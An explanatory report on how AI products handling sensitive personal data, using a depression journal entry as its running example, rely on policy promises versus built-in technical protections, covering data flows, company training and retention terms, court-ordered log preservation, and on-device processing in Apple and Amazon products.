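# Promised and built-in data protection in AI products that handle sensitive personal data

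## The difference between promising data protection and building it in

Data protection in AI products means the rules and technical measures that limit who can read, keep or reuse what people tell chatbots, transcription tools and assistants. Most of these products send the user's words to a company's servers, because the larger models need more memory and computing power than a phone has. The user cannot see what happens to the words after that.

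A company can make two kinds of claims about data protection. A policy claim is a promise about what the company will or will not do with data it is able to read or keep, such as "we do not train our models on your conversations". An architectural claim is a statement that the system's design prevents a named party from reading, keeping or linking data, such as "your conversations never leave your phone". An employee can break a policy claim with an ordinary database query, but breaking an architectural claim requires a change to the product or a flaw in it, and outsiders can sometimes spot either.

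### A note about depression

Suppose someone dictates this into a journal app: "Three hours' sleep again. Went up to 100 mg of sertraline on Monday and haven't told Dr. Brandt." They then ask the app to summarize the month.

The note is sensitive personal data under European Union law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists the special categories: data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify a person; data concerning health; and data about sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may not process any of these unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data also count if someone can deduce a listed trait from them, so the name of an antidepressant very probably suffices, even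 if the note doesn't contain the word "depression".

The United States has no general equivalent. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects identifiable health information only when it is held by health insurers, claims clearinghouses, most doctors and hospitals, or their contractors. It usually doesn't cover a journal app that people download for themselves, so HIPAA protects a sentence in Dr. Brandt's files but not the same sentence in the app. Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 applies to ordinary businesses and covers information about a consumer's physical or mental health, including information a company infers. A definition that suits AI products has to be about as broad and include anything in the Article 9 categories, plus health information whether or not HIPAA applies to whoever holds it.

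Even this may give too much weight to the words themselves. In *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, Pohle (2019) objects that most scholars still treat sensitivity as a property of information, although others refuted the idea long ago. For example, "Stayed in on Sunday" reveals little until it is read with the rest of the month's entries.

### Where the note goes

The first copy is a recording. Speech recognition software turns it into text, either on the phone or on a server. If it uses a server, whoever runs that server gets the voice as well as the words. The app then stores the text, where it can be accessed by any analytics or crash-reporting code the developers included and by anyone who can unlock the phone. If the phone backs up to a cloud account, another copy may go there.

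To get the summary, the app sends the model a prompt, which is everything in one request, including attached files and earlier conversation. A prompt about one bad night can contain a month of entries.

The phone normally sends the prompt using encryption in transit, which scrambles data travelling between two machines so that only the holder of a key can restore it, as HTTPS does for websites. The owner of the Wi-Fi network can't read the note, but can still see which server the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much it sent. This is a side-channel leak, meaning that information escapes through timing, message size or physical signals rather than content. The protection ends at the server, which decrypts the note and has it in plain text.

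That server usually belongs to the journal company, which probably doesn't run its own model. It forwards the prompt to a provider, the company that runs the AI model and receives the user's input, or to a gateway that passes requests on to many providers. Requests sent through gateways often go through more than one intermediary, each of which sees the whole prompt and answer, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of research at the security company Dragos. For that research, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) seeded two million prompts with canaries, unique fake secrets whose later use shows that someone read the data. The canaries exposed breaches at three providers and showed that some providers ignored settings for zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. The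 gateway OpenRouter then dropped three providers and withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which providers offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were only a precaution, and the research showed no breach of the gateway itself, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

The provider runs a trained model on a prompt to produce an answer, a step called inference. An ordinary server holds the prompt unencrypted in memory during this step, so an administrator of the machine, or an intruder who has gained an administrator's privileges, can copy it.

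Companies also keep logs for billing, finding faults and catching abuse. The EDPB Support Pool of Experts' *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), which outside contractors wrote for the European Data Protection Board, warns that monitoring logs may retain users' interactions and leak them. In November 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax disclosed that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded prompts, stored them in a security log and automatically visited some of them. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, the affected requests included some under ZDR. MiniMax has since switched the mechanism off on the routes it identified and deleted the addresses. If the journal note had contained a private link to a shared album, the company's software might have opened it.

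Engineers sometimes replace the user's name or phone number in a log with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data, though nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash alone by reversing the computation. Changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different hash, so hashes work well for checking whether two files or programs are identical. They are much less effective at hiding people's identities, because there are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer can hash them all and look for the match.

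Companies usually encrypt stored copies at rest, which means they scramble the data on the disk. This keeps a thief who steals the disk from reading the note, but an employee can still read it by querying the database through the company's own software, because that software has the key. When the user deletes the note, it disappears from the live database but remains in last week's backup until the company overwrites or destroys that backup.

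People may read the note as well. Providers commonly let staff or contractors look at conversations that an automated filter has flagged. A self-harm filter could easily flag an entry about sleeplessness and a secretly raised dose, so strangers may be more likely to read the most private entries than ordinary ones, such as a recipe. If the terms allow it, the provider can also train a later model on the text. Models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and repeat them, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the text from a model already trained on it.

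### What each approach asks the user to trust

A company could make a promise about each of these stops. At many of them, it could also put up a technical barrier, at some expense. *Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) calls these two approaches "privacy-by-policy" and "privacy-by-architecture". Under privacy-by-policy, a company tells people what it does with their data and gives them a choice about it. Under privacy-by-architecture, it collects as little identifiable data as it can, favours anonymisation, and leaves storage and processing on the user's side. *Designing for Privacy*, a set of lecture slides (Kafura, 2009), summarises the distinction as one between the rules that control a system and the way the system is built.

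Protection by policy and protection by architecture fail in different ways. Pearson (2013), in *Privacy by Design with or without Information Security?*, summarises the 2009 paper on this point. Bad actors, mistakes and government orders can all defeat protection by policy, while protection by architecture fails only if the technology fails, or if new data or new technology gets around it. If the journal note is protected by policy, the user has to trust the journal company, the gateway, the provider and everyone there with access, and trust that no court or agency will demand the text. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development (2020)* makes a similar comparison for AI, saying that software mechanisms can set tighter bounds on the use of people's data than privacy agreements do.

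Built-in protection can be lost even when the technology works, because whoever supplies the technology can change it. Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park (2022) use WhatsApp as an example in *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy*. Its end-to-end encryption is supposed to keep messages secret even from WhatsApp, but WhatsApp writes the app that encrypts them and could switch off the protection in an update. They argue that cryptography moves trust away from the provider and towards the wider community of experts who examine such systems. That is still an improvement, provided the experts have the access they need and someone actually examines the system.

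Developers can build data protection into an AI product in several ways. The simplest is local processing, in which the model runs on the user's own device and no prompt is sent to a server. If the model is too big for the device, the app can mask names or encrypt the input before sending it. Alternatively, the provider can run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields running code and its data from the machine's owner.

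Shielding data with hardware does little for users who don't know what code is running behind the shield. The hardware therefore computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded on the machine, called a measurement, and sends it to a remote party in a signed statement called an attestation. The measurement is a string of characters that means nothing by itself, but it becomes informative if the company enters it in a transparency log, a public, append-only list of software measurements that anyone can inspect, and offers a reproducible build, a process by which anyone can turn the published source code into exactly the program that runs. A protection's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, which can be a lot for a cloud service.

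Controlled persistence governs what remains after the answer is sent back to the phone, which none of the above does. It places technical limits on what data a system stores, where, for how long and under whose encryption key.

### Turning "your data is private" into a claim

The slogan "your data is private" is too vague because it could describe almost any of these arrangements. Pohle borrows two questions from the security field, "Secure from whom?" and "Secure against what?", and shows how easily specialists misunderstand each other when they leave them out. Statisticians who study anonymisation worry about outside attackers, whereas data protection law treats the organisation holding the data as a possible attacker too. A journal company could therefore meet the statisticians' standard even if its own staff read every entry.

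A claim that someone can check has to name the data, the party, the act it rules out, the period, and the conditions under which it holds. As a policy claim, the slogan might become:

> Neither we nor our model provider will keep the text of your notes or summaries for more than 30 days after you request a summary, unless our abuse filter flags them or a court orders us to keep them.

As an architectural claim it might become:

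> We cannot read your recordings, notes or summaries while you use version 4 of the app in offline mode, with cloud backup turned off, on a phone that nobody has tampered with.

Both are less reassuring than the original, but they make the gaps visible. The first leaves out the gateway and allows anyone at either company to read the note during the 30 days. The second doesn't cover the record that the user opened the app at four in the morning.

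Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, set out a stricter form for research consortia, with six elements: the protected asset, the observer, the channel through which the observer might learn something, the disclosure that the parties permit, the guarantee, and the evidence for it. They also tie each claim to a particular version of the workflow and a period of validity. The five parts above are a plainer version for consumer products. They leave out evidence because a company can state a claim clearly without having any. The permitted disclosure is worth adding whenever something has to leave the phone, because even a summary that the user wants to email to Dr. Brandt is a disclosure.

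Kotevska and colleagues also show why checking claims one at a time isn't enough. In their invented scenario, a hospital helps to train a shared model. Its records never leave a protected enclave, the server can't see its individual contribution, and the finished model passes its release tests. Although no single protection has failed, another member of the consortium may be able to work out that the hospital took part in a given period by combining the public membership list, the timing of training rounds and the finished model's behaviour. The journal app could have the same problem if the gateway logs accounts and times but no text, and the provider keeps text and times but no accounts. Both logging claims can be accurate, but anyone who obtains both logs can match the times and identify who wrote a note.

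### Why products mix the two

Almost all products combine promises with built-in protection. An app that does all its inference on the phone still has accounts, payments and crash reports, and a company that can update its app implicitly promises not to ship a harmful update. A promise to delete files after 30 days, in turn, depends on a program that deletes them on time. Pearson describes a "sticky policy" that combines the two: a machine-readable part of the contract stays attached to the data as it moves through the cloud, and the system grants access only to requests that satisfy it.

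Companies have financial reasons to promise data protection rather than build it in. Building in strong protection can require costly cryptography and a more complicated system, and it limits the data a company has for research and advertising, so in Pearson's summary it often looks too expensive or restrictive. Encryption in transit spread because it protects both customers and companies from outsiders, but Balsa and colleagues observe that few organisations have adopted technology that protects users from the organisation itself.

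Design alone can't settle what data may be used for, even where a company pays to build protection in. Pohle makes this point about processing on the user's device. The GDPR places responsibility on whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, and that can be a company whose servers never receive the data, although some scholars had assumed that the law doesn't apply to the software's maker if personal data never leave the device. An employer could give its staff a journal app that analyses every entry on the phone and sends the personnel department only a weekly burnout score, and it would still be true that no note leaves the phone.

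A better design would keep the score on the phone too, since it is itself data about health, but somebody first had to decide that the employer shouldn't have it. Engineers can turn a flow of information up or down, as an essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly puts it, but the judgement about which flows are acceptable has to come from outside engineering. This objection to relying on architecture has less force where the design keeps a party from learning anything at all. A provider that can't read or keep the note can't train on it, whatever its terms allow. Where somebody has to receive a result, such as a summary or a score, promises and law still have to set the limits on what they may do with it.

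## What policy promises cover and what overrides them

Nearly every policy promise has exceptions, and companies seldom print them next to the promise. The journal company's download page might say "we never train on your notes", while the exceptions for abuse filters, contractors and court orders are in another document two links away.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI describe their handling of chats. By some estimates, these six US developers have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents that the sign-up screens and settings pointed to, bringing the total to 28, six of them for OpenAI. They labelled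 the passages by hand, mostly using categories from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels. In nearly every case, the secondary documents disclosed practices that the main policy left out.

This method can establish only what the companies write, and even that was sometimes unclear. The study's main finding is that all six train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its policies don't mention AI training. That finding relies on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot, and the study's comparison table lists the company as "Not Specified". The table also lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but according to the text, all six appear to keep at least some chats that long, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Four of the six appear to train on children's chats, though for some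 this is an inference, because they accept users from the age of 13 and don't mention treating children's data differently.

Training defaults have changed little since. In April 2026, King and Saade's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* repeated the finding about all six and added that at least two major chatbots offer no way to opt out. More recently, companies have begun using chatbot conversations for advertising. Meta uses what people tell its chatbot to target ads on its social networks, and by March 2026 OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT that draw on the conversation.

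### Five common promises and their exceptions

A company's promise not to train on consumers' chats usually applies only if they turn off a setting that allows training by default, and most people never change default settings. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", wording that King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

Opting out of training does not exclude every conversation. Someone who presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer typically gives the company permission to use that conversation. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also allow the company to train on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out. This exception may cover the entries that led someone to opt out, such as those about sleeplessness and a secret dose.

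A company that promises not to train its "foundation models" (the large general-purpose models behind its products) on user data hasn't ruled out using that data to train smaller models that detect abuse. Many promises also don't cover de-identified data, which is text with names and account numbers removed. Microsoft was the only one of the six companies to describe removing such details from chats before training. Even after that, a note that still contains a dose, a date and a doctor's name may identify its writer.

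Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term with a fairly narrow meaning. When a business sends prompts to a model through a provider's programming interface (API), the provider normally stores them for a while, often 30 days, to look for abuse. Under ZDR, the provider agrees to skip that storage. Providers generally offer ZDR to businesses that apply, so a company that runs a journaling product might have it, but the person writing the journal can't get it directly.

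ZDR covers content but usually leaves out metadata, such as the account, the time and the length of each request. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata from corporate customers, and it is hard to find out exactly what it contains, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (2026). ZDR also generally excludes features that need storage, such as keeping files available between requests. Providers make further exceptions for legal duties and serious abuse. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's developer documentation allowed it to keep, for human review, images that its scanner had flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic kept the results of its safety filters. ZDR also doesn't stop the provider from reading a prompt during inference.

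Companies that promise limited human review typically mean that staff look at a conversation only to investigate abuse, answer a support request, comply with the law or improve the product. Product improvement can be a broad category. Google and OpenAI both disclose that people review chats for training, and Google asks users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, but this may not conceal who wrote them. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from the material.

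The promise "We do not sell your data" is often true, but it still allows a company to make money from the data and share it. The company can charge advertisers to show their messages to people who have mentioned insomnia, and it can pass data to subcontractors. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers the health records that users connect to ChatGPT, rules out selling data but allows disclosure to vendors that provide hosting, customer service and safety monitoring. It also allows disclosure to other parties in a business transaction, under a legal obligation, or if OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

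Companies usually take up to 30 days to delete data on request, and they may keep what they need for legal or safety reasons. In 2025, for example, Google kept ordinary Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but kept chats that a reviewer had seen for three years.

### Consumer, business and health-sector contracts

Paying business customers usually get the stronger promises by default. Developers typically exclude business data from training unless the organisation opts in, but include consumer data unless the person opts out, which King and colleagues call a two-tiered system. Business contracts often also require the provider to process data only on the customer's instructions, report breaches and list its subcontractors. However, the customer is the organisation, so if an employee pastes the depression note into a chatbot on a work account, the contract limits what the provider may do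 with the note but may well let the employer read it.

A US hospital that gives patient records to an AI company needs a business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires between a healthcare organisation and a supplier that handles patient information for it. The agreement limits how the supplier may use and disclose the records, and requires it to bind its subcontractors to the same limits and to return or destroy the records when the agreement ends, if feasible. The government can also penalise the supplier directly for certain violations.

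Consumers who upload the same records themselves get none of this, and each company sets its own rules for them, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI doesn't offer a business associate agreement for its consumer health product and directs hospitals and doctors to separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

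### The claims of one health product, sorted

OpenAI announced the consumer product ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate area of ChatGPT for a limited group of users (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July it opened a revised version to adults across the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT can use in any conversation. The table sorts the main claims from these two announcements, the privacy notice, and OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* as it stood on 3 November 2026.

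| OpenAI's claim | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use connected records to train foundation models or target ads | Policy | OpenAI's systems can read the records, and the company undertakes not to use them this way |
| It doesn't sell personal data | Policy | Vendors may still receive the data |
| It deletes synced records within 30 days after a user disconnects the source | Policy | Users can't see the deletion, and details already in their chats remain |
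| It encrypts all chats at rest and in transit | Architectural, against outsiders only | Encryption stops disk thieves and eavesdroppers, but OpenAI can decrypt the chats |
| Memories from the original health area cannot personalise chats elsewhere | Architectural, within the product only | The design separates two parts of ChatGPT and leaves OpenAI's own access as it was |
| Connected data get "additional encryption protections" | Too vague to tell | OpenAI doesn't explain who holds the keys or whom the encryption keeps out |
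| "Purpose-built encryption and isolation" protect health chats (January) | Too vague to tell | Isolation could mean a separate database or only a separate tab |
| Users decide when ChatGPT can use connected data | Too vague to tell | The control could be a technical block or an instruction to the model |
| Additional safeguards check that any sharing matches the user's request | Too vague to tell | OpenAI doesn't describe the check or how often it fails |

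None of the protections described in the architectural claims prevents OpenAI from reading a record. That is normal for a chatbot on ordinary servers. The vague claims are a bigger problem because a user can't tell what would count as breaking them.

Product changes have also weakened some of the separation. The January version kept health conversations in a separate space, but more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place outside it, so OpenAI let the July version use connected data in any conversation. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using that data. From September, new connections instead followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions".

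The table leaves out one promise because OpenAI's documents conflict on it. According to the July announcement, OpenAI doesn't train its foundation models on conversations that use connected health data, whatever the user's training setting. The help page still included this promise on 3 November. But under the privacy notice dated 19 November, OpenAI may use such conversations, and content derived from the data, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Either the promise changed that month or the two documents already conflicted. Under the notice, OpenAI doesn't train on a synced prescription for 100 mg of sertraline, but it may train on a chat in which ChatGPT mentions the dose.

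### When the terms change

Consumer terms normally reserve the company's right to change its promises for the future. For several years Anthropic trained on consumer conversations with Claude only if the user had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless the user opted out. Existing users had to choose by a deadline that autumn, in a pop-up window with the training switch already on. Anyone who left it on also agreed to let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms covered new chats and the whole of any old chat the user resumed. Business and API customers kept their existing terms.

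Companies don't always tell users when they change a policy. Most email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to secondary documents, according to King and colleagues. OpenAI promises in its health notice to publish updates on the same page, and says it "may" send an email or notification if the change is material.

Large customers' terms can change too, but these customers are in a better position than people using a journal app, few of whom have their own AI model to switch to. In June 2026 Anthropic changed the policy for its flagship model, Fable, to let it retain customers' data, which it says it does only to check for misuse. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton then restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models,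 and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

### When a court wants the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence and argued that OpenAI was destroying some of it by deleting chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice from the court. OpenAI therefore had to keep deleted and temporary chats that it had promised users it would erase within 30 days.

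The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a ZDR agreement. According to OpenAI, it didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or API customers with such an agreement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

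The publishers' lawyers also wanted to read the conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected that, and Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. A protective order gives users some protection by restricting what the lawyers may do with the text, but this too relies on a promise, made by people the users have never dealt with.

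OpenAI's privacy policy, like almost all of them, made an exception for legal obligations, so OpenAI didn't break the policy by complying with one. Customers whose text OpenAI hadn't been storing were the least affected. Police can also demand chats in criminal investigations, and King and Saade warn that chats may reveal far more about a person's emotions than a search history would.

### When the promise passes through resellers

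The journal's user has an agreement with the journal company. The company has an agreement with a gateway, and the gateway has agreements with the providers that run the models. The user has no contract with the provider and may not know its name. If the journal company promises zero data retention (ZDR), its promise depends on the gateway's, which depends on the provider's. Moore's canaries showed that some providers ignored ZDR settings, and the gateway learned of this only afterwards.

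Under European law, a company that processes personal data on another's behalf must bind its subcontractors to the same data protection obligations, and remains liable to its customer if they fail to meet them. This helps the journal company recover its losses after a breach, but doesn't help anyone find out that one has happened. The exceptions also accumulate along the chain. If the gateway keeps prompts for a day to find faults and the provider keeps flagged ones for two years, the journal company can't truthfully promise anything stricter unless it negotiates both exceptions away.

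### The dispute over Buckmaster's prompts

Even a customer who has read all the terms can't see what happens to the data. A dispute over a mathematical proof in September 2026 drew unusual public attention to this lack of visibility. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for about a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic but was collaborating in a private capacity. They were trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. They used several AI tools, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and made their main breakthrough on 15 August. On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work took about 10,000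 agents and cost "millions of dollars".

In a statement published the day before, Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He was alarmed to learn in a call with OpenAI that its proof added a smooth outside force to the equations, because the two had quietly chosen the same route and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training. He wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used."

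OpenAI has given two written answers. In its announcement, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It added that, "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later, it gave the New York Times a firmer statement, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) reproduces. This time OpenAI "categorically" ruled out that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the preceding two months had affected the system, even through training.

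Both answers can be true. The denial covers the breakthrough in August, and so probably the most valuable drafts, but not the earlier months of the project or any of Alpöge's prompts. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck insisted at a press briefing that the pair's work had played no part, although the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. That similarity doesn't prove OpenAI used their work, because Buckmaster credits the basic idea to published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could have started from the same papers.

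It isn't clear that anyone broke a promise, since Buckmaster doesn't mention which training setting his account had. If it allowed training, the terms probably permitted OpenAI to learn from his drafts. He couldn't check what happened to them, because Codex doesn't give customers a record of which employees opened a session or which training runs included it. OpenAI may have had trouble checking too, at least for older data. De-identification protects customers by removing their names from the text, but this makes a particular customer's text harder to find later. King and colleagues also point out that once a model has trained on a passage, it is practically impossible to isolate what that passage contributed.

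Willison, a software developer, has long complained that AI companies don't explain what they mean by using data to "improve model performance". He once asked someone at OpenAI whether a password-like key that a user accidentally exposed to Codex could turn up in another user's answer. The person assured him that the company works hard to prevent this, but wouldn't describe how.

### What promises can do that design often can't

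A written promise still gives a business customer grounds to sue and a regulator grounds to act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that doesn't follow its own published privacy policy. Promises are easiest to enforce when they are specific. An investigator can establish whether a company kept a note for more than 30 days, but would struggle to establish whether it provided "layered protections".

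Promises can also limit what data is used for, which is hard to enforce through a product's design. To summarise a month of journal entries, a model has to process the line about sertraline, and the same processing could just as easily add the user to a target list for sleeping pill advertisements. A contract can allow the summary but forbid the journal company to create that list or to pass the summary to an insurer, even though its servers are able to send it.

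Staff conduct also calls for rules. Suppose a contractor opens the note because the self-harm filter flagged it, and recognises Dr. Brandt's patient as a neighbour. The system may have worked as intended, and encryption can't stop the contractor from repeating what the note said. A confidentiality clause can at least forbid this and give the company grounds to dismiss anyone who does it.

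## Processing on the device, and sending only masked or encrypted data

The journal company could drop most of these promises if it never received the note. When the model runs on the phone, the company has no prompt to log, train on or hand over to a court. If the phone isn't powerful enough, the app can mask or encrypt the text before sending it. Running a model locally costs little and works today, but only with fairly small models. Masking also costs little, but it can miss sensitive details. Computing on encrypted text is still extremely slow.

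### How a model runs on a phone

For local processing, the app or the operating system first downloads a file containing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. When the user asks for a summary of the month's entries, the phone loads those parameters into memory and runs inference. It splits the entries into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through the model and generates the summary one token at a time. The app then saves the summary, or shows it once and discards it. All the steps after the download work in flight mode.

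Memory is the main constraint. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per parameter, and they or others then shrink it by rounding each parameter to about 4 bits, which costs some accuracy. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum is:

8,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4,000,000,000 bytes, or 4 GB

At 16 bits the same model would need 16 GB, more than most phones have. The phone also needs working memory for the text, because the model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta lets anyone download, those results normally take up about 128 KB per token. A month of journal entries might come to 8,000 tokens, or roughly 1 GB. With the 4 GB that the model needs at 4 bits, the total is 5 GB, on a phone that may have 8 GB for the operating system and every open app.

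Memory also limits speed, since the phone has to reread nearly all the parameters for each new token. A phone that can read 60 GB a second from memory could generate at most 15 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, which is still faster than most people read.

Phone makers often choose smaller models. The on-device model that Apple described in 2025 has about 3 billion parameters, most of them stored in 2 bits each, so it takes up less than 1 GB and can stay in memory without pushing out everything else.

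Small models do best at tasks where the user supplies the text, such as correcting, shortening or sorting it. They can store fewer facts than larger models and are worse at long chains of reasoning. *Current limitations*, from the encryption company Belfort, describes Llama 3.1 8B, which the company uses, as good at focused tasks but far behind today's best models in reasoning and knowledge. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models of the same size are better.

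Laptops can run larger models than phones can. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, runs in 16 GB of memory, and OpenAI reported benchmark results similar to those of o3-mini, a cloud model it had launched in January. Also in August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best cloud models of six to twelve months earlier. However, benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of small models, few people own such a card, and the gap between local and cloud models is wider on phones.

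How much this matters depends on the question. A model running on a phone can probably list the nights on which the journal's user slept badly. Answering whether sertraline is safe with a new migraine tablet requires knowledge of both drugs, and a small model is more likely to give a confident wrong answer. Many products therefore run some features locally and send others to a server.

### What "runs on your device" leaves open

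Taken strictly, the claim means that the software sends no prompt to a server. The user then does not have to trust the gateway, the provider or the provider's staff with the text, but a court can still demand the phone.

The claim covers only the prompt, though, and an app can send other data. Many apps contain telemetry, code that reports how people use them, including when someone opens the journal at four in the morning. Crash reports can reveal more. If the app fails while the model is running, the report may include part of the phone's memory, which may contain the entry about the secret dose.

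Cloud backup can copy the whole journal to a server even though inference happens locally. On an iPhone, the iCloud backup normally includes an app's documents unless the developer or the user excludes them. Apple holds the keys to those backups and can decrypt them unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection, which leaves the keys on the user's own devices.

Other software on the device may also have access to the text. A third-party keyboard with network access can transmit what the user types, an app with accessibility permissions can read the screen, and Microsoft's Recall feature saves regular snapshots of the screen. A local model can also leak text through its tools. If it searches the web for "sertraline 100 mg insomnia", the search engine receives the query.

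A claim of on-device processing is sometimes true of only one step. A transcription app may turn speech into text on the phone, advertise "on-device transcription", and then send the transcript to a cloud model for the summary. The provider then receives the full text of what was said, though not the audio. A company that wants to avoid this ambiguity has to say which step runs where, and what the app does when the local model can't handle a task.

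### Which Apple features leave the device

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, processes some requests on the device and sends others to a cloud service called Private Cloud Compute. Apple designed the service to delete each request after answering it and to keep Apple from learning who sent it.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, worked out which requests go where. They switched off a Mac's built-in system protection, which let them watch the messages that its background programs exchange. When they summarised a text in the Notes app, the request went to one program that receives all such requests, while another decided whether the local model could deal with it. Only if it couldn't did a further program send the request to Apple's cloud. The researchers later found the same design on an iPhone 16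 of the kind Apple supplies for security research. They tested individual features on version 15.4 of macOS, with these results:

| Where the feature appears | Stays on the Mac | Goes to Apple's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools, available in most apps | Proofread, Rewrite, and changes of tone | Summarize, Create Key Points, Make List, Make Table, custom instructions |
| Mail | Automatic preview summaries | Summarize, Smart Reply |
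| Image features | Image generation, custom emoji, photo cleanup | None |

Someone who keeps a journal in Notes can therefore proofread the entry about sertraline without it leaving the Mac. If they choose Summarize from the same menu, the entry goes to a data centre. The Mac shows no notice when this happens, and Apple offers no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. Users can disconnect from the network to see which features stop working. Otherwise, their best option is a report in the privacy settings, which lists requests to Private Cloud Compute only after they have been sent.

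In Dittmar and colleagues' test, automatic email previews stayed on the Mac, and an email left it only for the Summarize and Smart Reply features. They overstate this result when they write that all of a user's emails go to the cloud for summarising once Apple Intelligence is enabled. Apple released macOS 15.4 in spring 2025 and may since have moved features between the device and the cloud.

Apple's cloud is a much better place to send a journal entry than an ordinary server, if it works as Apple intends. Apple has said publicly that Apple Intelligence uses both local and cloud models, but users can't tell from that statement whether a particular entry leaves their device. A small icon beside the cloud features would let them see this, and a local-only switch would let them keep entries on the device, though they would lose those features.

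### How Amazon withdrew a local setting

A user who has checked where a product processes data can't rely on the answer for long, because the company can change it. Until March 2025, some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers and smart displays could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process their spoken commands itself. The setting was available only in the United States, in English and on three models.

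On 14 March, Amazon emailed users of an Echo privacy setting to say that it would be removed on 28 March. Amazon confirmed the change to Jackson, whose *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025) reports that any Echo still using the setting on that date would switch automatically to "Don't Save Recordings". With that setting, the Echo sends recordings to Amazon, which promises to delete them after processing. It also disables Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking.

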